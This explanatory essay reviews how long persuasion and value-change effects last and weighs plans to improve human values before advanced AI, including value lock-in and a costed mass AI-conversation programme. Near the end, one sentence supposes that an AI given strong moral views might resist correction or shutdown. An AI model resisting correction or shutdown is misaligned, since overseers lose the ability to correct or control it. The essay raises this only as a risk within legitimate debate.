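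A supportive environment might preserve a change even without new friends. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) combined 77 treatments meant to reduce hostility between American parties. Their average effect was 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and it faded within two weeks. Sean Westwood, one of the researchers, argues in Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025) that lasting improvement requires changes in how political leaders behave and in the incentives that fuel conflict. This is plausible, but the effects might have faded in a less hostile country too, so their fading doesn't show that the environment erased them.

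Kevin Munger's Twitter experiment, described by Paluck and colleagues, comes closer to isolating social pressure. Munger used automated accounts to rebuke men who had repeatedly used a racist slur against other users. Only rebukes from an account that appeared to belong to a white man with many followers reduced the abuse on average. That reduction shrank over the next two months, so the effect of a single reminder of a norm evidently fades. Munger did not test whether regular rebukes would have kept the abuse down.

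Finally, effects might last when people hear no counter-argument, but the evidence is mixed. The Miami canvassing effect persisted after an attack advertisement, while the effects of the conversations about jails were limited after voters had seen a counter-message. Opposing arguments are unlikely to be the main reason that effects fade, because effects also fade on subjects people rarely hear about. For example, most of the arguments about free trade and kidney markets no longer had a significant effect after seven weeks, and few participants could have met many opponents of kidney markets in that time.

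### Boosters

If effects fade because people forget, a second intervention might help. In their largest experiment, Maertens and colleagues showed people a short video about emotional manipulation, which improved their ability to recognise manipulative posts by 0.30 standard deviations. Nine days later, they randomly assigned people to different second videos.

| Second video | Effect 29 days after the first video | 95% interval |
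|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| The original again | 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.38 |
| A warning about the threat of misinformation | 0.26 | 0.12 to 0.40 |
| A reminder of how to spot the technique | 0.44 | 0.30 to 0.58 |

The reminder worked best, and the warning did not even make people more motivated to resist misinformation. But the final test came only about 20 days after the second video, so the reminder group had seen relevant material more recently than the group shown an unrelated video. A fairer comparison would also test people 29 days after the reminder. Repeating the original video added almost nothing, although it improved memory about as much as the reminder did, which is some evidence against the view that memory explains the whole effect.

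A study of 2,588 people suggests that repeating a message mainly delays the fading of its effect. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* compared one message about climate change with three, sent two days or a week apart. A week after treatment, 83% of the effect remained with three messages and 32% with one. But three messages did not persuade people more overall, and the difference in durability had disappeared by eight weeks, when only 6–8% of people remained persuaded.

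Attempts to reduce political hostility have had mixed results. *Why Depolarization is Hard* included two new experiments, one with 3,500 people that combined several treatments in one sitting and another with over 5,000 that repeated treatment over time. Neither approach produced substantially larger or more durable effects. However, in *Durably reducing partisan animosity through multiple scalable treatments* (Hall, Solomon and colleagues, 2025), three brief treatments over a week reduced hostility for at least a month, even towards a supporter of the other party whom participants knew and had named beforehand.

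The two results are compatible. The effects of three treatments may last a month without lasting longer than the effect of one treatment, and testing whether they last longer requires a group that receives only one. A temporary benefit like the one in the climate study could also still be present after a month.

These findings apply only loosely to values. A short video can help a person relearn how to spot emotional manipulation, and a test can check whether she gets the answer right. But there is no equivalent fact to relearn about whether universalism should come before achievement. A reminder might bring universalism to mind without raising its priority, as awe seems to do.

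Adding moral language to a message does not appear to make its effect last longer. *Testing the durability of persuasion from moral appeals about renewable energy* showed 4,488 people animated videos about replacing fossil fuels. Some versions explicitly called the issue a matter of right and wrong, citing harm to innocent people or the contamination of nature. Much of the effect of every version remained after three weeks, but the moral claims did not make it larger or more durable. The experiment measured persuasion about energy, so people's values might respond differently.

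Boosters would be relatively easy to deliver, since inoculation videos have already reached more than 5 million YouTube users in the United States and similar ones have had over 42 million views in Germany. In a useful experiment, researchers would repeat the benevolence exercise every few weeks for some people and give it once to others, then compare their value priorities a year after the last session.

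### What the follow-ups miss

Few follow-ups last as long as a year, and studies of AI are so recent that theirs could hardly be much longer. The conversations in the 2026 policy experiments, for example, began in October 2025. Teng and colleagues acknowledge that their two-week follow-up can't show whether changed moral judgments persist, strengthen or fade over months or years.

Drop-out may also make some effects look more durable than they are. In the video experiment, 5,703 people took the first test but the analysis at 29 days included only 2,220, so the shares of the initial effects that remained are based on comparing results from partly different groups of people.

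Researchers also tend to follow up the treatments that worked. Coppock chose seven of his experiments to repeat partly because the originals had large immediate effects, which is sensible because durability can't be measured without an initial effect. Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned second survey when their covert effect was tiny. Suppose three of ten treatments work at first, researchers follow up only those three, and half of each effect lasts. Published studies will report 50% durability, but a planner who picks one of the ten at random can expect, on average, a lasting effect only 15% as large as a successful treatment's initial effect.

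Selection can also make effects look less durable than they are. If the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations at first and 0.1 later, but luck doubles the first estimate to 0.4, the share retained will seem to be 25% instead of 50%. The later estimate can still be accurate, so planners should give more weight to the size of the remaining effect than to the share retained.

An effect that researchers can't detect may still exist. Coppock cites an experiment in which a news frame raised support for a bill by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. Ten days later, the estimated effect was 0.41 points, but only about half the participants had returned, so this estimate wasn't significantly different from either zero or the original effect. If an effect of 0.3 standard deviations shrank to 14% of its size, a simple comparison would need about 8,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting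 it.

Another survey of the 2026 participants might not show whether part of AI's effect is permanent. Two years after the conversations, the curve with a permanent part predicts an effect of about 1.8 points, and the curve in which the effect keeps fading, but ever more slowly, predicts 1.2. The last follow-up had a margin of error of about 1.5 points, more than twice the difference between those predictions.

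## What plans to improve human values before advanced AI need

Fading effects matter more for some plans than for others. A referendum campaign needs people to hold a view until polling day, but a plan to make humanity permanently kinder needs a change that outlasts the people who first experience it. Writers who want to improve human values before advanced AI arrives disagree about whose values have to change and for how long, and some of their plans hardly involve the general public.

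### Why some people would work on values before alignment

AI alignment means making an AI system behave as its designers intend. Jack Malde considers how valuable alignment would be in *Could it be more important to improve human values...?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He assumes that misaligned AI would cause extinction, to which he assigns a value of zero, and that aligned AI would build whatever world humanity's values favour. He argues that alignment could be worse than extinction if those values led to factory farming on an enormous scale.

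The argument fits into a simple equation:

expected value of the future = p × v

Here p is the probability that AI is aligned, and v is the value of the world that an aligned AI would create, from −1 for the worst to 1 for the best. Raising p helps only if v is positive, while raising v helps whenever p is above 0. If p is 0.5 and v is 0.2, raising p by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the expected value, and raising v by 0.1 adds 0.05.

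The equation doesn't show which of the two is easier to raise, and Malde admits that it is unclear which should come first if humanity's values are already good. He also accepted a reader's objection that misaligned AI might not cause extinction. If it would instead create a terrible world, aligning AI with poor human values could still be worthwhile, as long as the resulting world would be less terrible.

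Jacy Reese Anthis made a fuller case in *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion* (2018). Anthis co-founded the Sentience Institute, which studies how to extend moral concern to beings who now receive little of it. He worried that future societies would use digital minds as workers or experimental subjects without caring whether they suffer, much as people now treat farmed animals. He roughly guessed that there was a 5–30% chance that moral concern would never reach all sentient beings. He also thought few people were working on the problem, partly because almost nobody has a selfish reason to protect a program that mines asteroids, whereas everyone has one to stop AI from killing them.

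Anthis thinks the best objection is that technical research is probably easier than social change. But he is hopeful about persuasion because he thinks most people hold their narrow moral concern casually, unlike their religion or their devotion to their families. If he is right, it should be fairly easy to change their views at first. But they may hold their new views just as casually and easily slip back.

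### How values could become fixed

Anthis considers the work urgent because of value lock-in, in which the values of one period become fixed for a very long time. The philosopher William MacAskill explains how this could happen in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In his scenario, one government dominates the world after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. The government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of military and police robots, and store copies of it in several places. The government could reload the original from time to time to check that later versions had kept the same goals.

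Values have changed partly because people die and their children disagree with them. MacAskill points out that advanced technology could remove this source of change too. Leaders might live indefinitely, perhaps as digital copies of themselves, or design successors who share their values.

With lock-in, an intervention's effect would need to last only until powerful people fixed their values, because technology would preserve it from then on. A one-month change that reached the right people at the right time could shape the far future much more than a five-year change that faded just before those people fixed their values.

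Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* objects to the idea of permanent lock-in because even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That is a fair objection to permanence, but a billion years of bad values would still be worth worrying about.

### Whose values would have to change

The most demanding plan comes from the philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*. They argue that human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools and is dangerously unsuited to a world in which millions of people may soon be able to destroy life on Earth. They list AI, biological weapons and nanotechnology among the technologies that could give people this power.

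Harm is also easier to cause than to prevent. Persson and Savulescu note that any driver could kill several people by steering into a crowd, but most drivers never get the chance to save as many. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year programme that had to cover every country. Someone could cause a deadly epidemic much faster by releasing a modified strain in the world's major airports.

A plan to improve human values before advanced AI arrives has to reach nearly everyone, because a few malevolent people could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If one person in a million would use a weapon capable of causing one, a population of 8 billion contains 8,000 such people, and a treatment that halved the number would still leave 4,000. A small rise in average kindness would help little, especially as the most dangerous people would probably be among the last to volunteer.

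Persson and Savulescu think that moral education is probably not enough, so they want researchers to look for genetic or other biological methods. *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable* (Andersson, 2014) quotes their later admission that nobody had found a precise enough method and perhaps nobody ever would. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, John Harris argues that moral enhancement must consist largely of improving how people think, and he fears that biological treatment would take away the freedom to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu reply that treated people would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do today, and that society can also work on improving how people think.

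Anthis would mainly try to change society at large, but he concedes that influencing a few decision-makers, such as the designers of an AGI, might be enough. Gregory Lewis replied that if the designers' attitudes to animals are what matters, opening a petting zoo at the AI company DeepMind looks better than abolishing factory farming. He also doubted that their attitudes would be decisive. Designers who care little about animals might still build a system that learns better values, and designers who care a great deal could fail for other reasons, such as an arms race. Anthis answered that targeting researchers so directly would provoke a backlash, and that it is hard to shift a small group's values far from those of the society around it.

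Whose values need to change depends largely on whose wishes the AI follows. Another reader of Anthis's post pointed to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that AI should try to satisfy the preferences of people in general. Animals would then count only as far as people care about them, so public opinion would matter directly. If AI instead obeys the company or government that controls it, the values of a small group matter much more.

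Tobias Baumann, who studies how to reduce future suffering, suggests in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* that persuading only a small minority could bring much of the benefit, because some ways of preventing suffering are cheap enough to need little public concern. For example, societies already have basic welfare laws for farmed animals, although most people do little to help the animals. He thinks advocacy could be worthwhile even if society's values later return to where they started, as long as the people it recruits help shape advanced AI in the meantime.

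None of these writers relies on awe, intergroup contact or perspective-taking. Lewis's petting zoo comes closest to contact, and he offered it to challenge Anthis's priorities. Baumann's main examples of successful advocates are the writers Peter Singer and Brian Tomasik, who drew attention to the suffering of farmed and wild animals.

One plan does depend on mass participation. *Ethical co-evolution*, another forum post, proposes that millions of people rate moral dilemmas to teach AI systems human values. Participants would first learn about several ethical theories, and the hope is that they would become wiser as they taught. The nearest evidence is the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, in which people discussed 20 dilemmas with a chatbot, but the researchers followed up after only two weeks. The lessons might not have to last, though, if their main purpose is to improve the ratings people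 give on the day.

### The objection to spreading one's own values

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano rejected this kind of work in *Against moral advocacy* (2013). He thought that changing society's long-term values was far-fetched, and not particularly desirable even if it were possible.

*Considerations for growing the pie* quotes Christiano at length on some of his reasons. People with different values can use their resources either to make the future better by almost everyone's standards or to win a larger share of it for their own side. Suppose two groups with opposing views on punishment each spend $10 million on persuasion, and their campaigns cancel out. Together they have spent $20 million without changing opinion, and both would have preferred to spend it on preventing a pandemic. Christiano would often cooperate in such a situation even with no realistic hope that the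 other side would do the same. He also gives some weight to other people's considered preferences for their own sake, and notes that a cause most people support attracts more help.

Baumann replies that different groups' values are almost never exact opposites, since nobody wants to minimise everyone's welfare. Advocacy can also give people arguments that help them reflect. Anthis adds that he never hears anyone say, "But I like to keep my moral circle small!" These replies are more convincing for some values than for others. Greater concern for animals could make meat more expensive, so farmers and many shoppers would lose, but almost nobody loses when other people become more willing to admit mistakes.

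According to Anthis, Christiano also expects humanity to reach good values in the long run through reflection, partly because the range of human values is not very broad. If so, it might be best to keep civilisation safe and leave the moral questions for later.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that reflection will lead people to the same values. They compare it to two people walking from the same spot, who will still be close after ten metres but could be far apart after 100 miles. People agree about health and wealth today partly because both are useful for almost any purpose, and that agreement may break down when technology lets everyone pursue more specific aims. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that much past progress came from oppressed groups who demanded it, but chickens can't do this, and companies could design digital minds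 that never complain.

This dispute is partly about timing. If people will have centuries to reflect after advanced AI arrives, the delay in Christiano's approach does little harm. But if powerful people lock in their values first, that reflection may come too late to influence them.

### Routes that don't need lasting change in millions of people

MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) surveys ways to improve the long-term future, most of which don't require ordinary people to have better values than they do now.

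Laws can preserve the effect of a temporary majority. If support for protecting digital minds rose for six months, a parliament could pass a law that stayed in force after opinion fell back. The law might also change opinion later. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and how most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

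But MacAskill also wants major new laws and institutions to expire after, for example, 20 years unless lawmakers renew them, because nobody yet knows what rights AI systems should have or how people should use resources in space. Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements, and its members started negotiating permanent ones five years later. An expiry date protects society from a bad law passed in a moment of enthusiasm, but supporters of a good law also have to win another vote to keep it.

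Better institutions can get better results from the values people already have. One reader of Andersson's essay credited shared economic interests with keeping peace between France and Germany, and international cooperation with ending smallpox. MacAskill suggests better voting methods, such as approval voting, which lets people support more than one candidate. He also wants safeguards to stop a small group from using AI to seize power.

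Education reaches people before their values settle, so lasting change is more plausible than in adults. But education is slow. A ten-year-old who starts a new moral curriculum in 2027 will not turn 18 until 2035.

Another option is to choose decision-makers who already have good values, which avoids the need to change anyone's values. MacAskill notes that voters, investors, journalists and customers have some influence over who leads governments and AI companies. So do machine learning researchers, because they can choose which company to work for, though they will lose most of that influence once AI can do their research. He warns people to be sceptical of their own ability to identify responsible candidates, particularly if they conclude that they are the most responsible candidate.

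Companies could also train good values into AI itself. MacAskill thinks it would be easier to give AI a good method of moral reasoning than a complete set of correct moral views, because a system with a roughly sound method could correct its own mistakes. Such a system might also give leaders better advice by objecting when they propose something selfish. However, he doubts companies will build it, since they want products that behave predictably and avoid controversy. An AI with strong moral views might also be more likely to resist correction or shutdown.

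Finally, governments could delay choices that are hard to reverse. MacAskill suggests treaties to postpone large claims on resources in space, and ways to slow AI development if it becomes very fast. He thinks American and Chinese leaders would both prefer a slower pace in that case, though each country would be tempted to break an agreement and pull ahead. A ten-year delay would give education time to work, but it would also make a brief intervention today less useful, because its effect would have to last ten years longer.

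### One conversation each for 100 million people

If 100 million people each had a 14-minute conversation with an AI that argues for wider moral concern, they would spend about 23 million hours talking. If the programme ran day and night for 30 days, about 32,000 conversations would be under way at any moment.

Estimating the effect requires several assumptions:

- Everyone accepts the invitation and finishes the conversation.
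- Moral concern responds as opinions about British policies did in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and their result after five to ten months holds at ten months.
- Answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 points out of 100, and people start out evenly divided.
- Nobody runs a rival campaign, and participants don't influence anyone else.

| Time since the conversation | Average shift (points out of 100) | Extra supporters |
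|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9 | 17 million |
| Ten months | 1.9 (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3) | 2.5 million (0.5 to 4.4 million) |
| Two years | 1.2 to 1.8 | 1.6 to 2.4 million |

The last row is a projection from the two slowing decay curves in the previous section. At ten months, the programme would have one extra supporter for about every nine hours of conversation.

The first two assumptions are optimistic. If only one person in five accepted, and stating the programme's aim openly halved the effect, inviting 100 million people would leave about 250,000 extra supporters after ten months. Those people would have changed their opinion on one question, but might not have changed their values.

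Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, the Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Another co-founder expected a basic version even sooner, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). If Hassabis is right, the effects of conversations held in December 2026 would need to last roughly two to three years. Even Rokeach, who tracked some of his students' behaviour for 21 months, did not follow anyone that long.

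A planner could get a much larger effect by holding the conversations just before an important decision. In this example, they would produce 17 million extra supporters on the day, almost seven times as many as remain after ten months. That could work for an election, which has a set date, but it would be harder to time a campaign around a decision that an AI company makes in private.

### The best case for brief interventions, and against them

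Even the smaller figure could be enough to change the result of a close vote. An extra 2.5 million supporters among 100 million voters would turn a 49% minority into a 51.5% majority, and the resulting law could outlast the shift in opinion. A visible majority might also influence people who never had the conversation, by changing what they consider normal.

Repeating a 14-minute conversation every month for three years would take each person only about eight and a half hours. The evidence that repetition makes effects more durable is weak. Even if it doesn't, support could stay higher for as long as people kept taking part, provided each conversation restored part of the previous effect.

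Averages could also hide very large changes in a few people. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* quotes MacAskill praising Benjamin Lay, an eccentric early opponent of slavery, and saying that moral progress needs people willing to endure ridicule. If one participant in 100,000 became a campaigner like Lay, a programme for 100 million people would produce 1,000 of them. An experiment with a few thousand participants would almost certainly miss this effect. There is no evidence that it happens, but it would fit Baumann's argument that a committed minority can be enough.

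The first objection is that rivals could use the same methods. A chatbot can argue for either side, so a government that wanted its citizens to care less about foreigners could run the same programme with different instructions. MacAskill warns that very powerful methods of persuasion could give power to whoever used them first. Supporters can reply that rivals will use these methods anyway, and that holding back would leave them unopposed. But that is at least as good an argument for rules against hidden persuasion as for competing with rivals, and the side with the most money or the most popular chatbot would have the advantage in any competition.

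Even without rivals, someone would have to decide which values are better. Andersson argues that if people are morally flawed, their flaws will affect any programme they design to improve morality. Owen Schaefer pointed out in the comments on Andersson's essay that the same objection applies to ordinary moral education, which also relies on fallible adults. He suggested that people's moral judgement might usually be reliable but occasionally fail disastrously, in which case they could use their good judgement to prevent the failures.

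Schaefer's reply is strongest where people already agree, for instance that cruelty for fun is wrong, and helps less with contested questions, such as how much an animal's suffering counts against a person's livelihood. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* argues that AI developers should not lock in the moral opinions of any group, including humanity as a whole today. The same caution could apply to a mass programme run shortly before lock-in.

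One safeguard would be for people with opposing moral views to agree in advance on what counts as an improvement. They might accept a programme that helped participants explain an opponent's position fairly or notice when new facts should change their minds. They would be much less likely to agree on a programme to increase concern for animals or digital minds, the change Anthis most wants.
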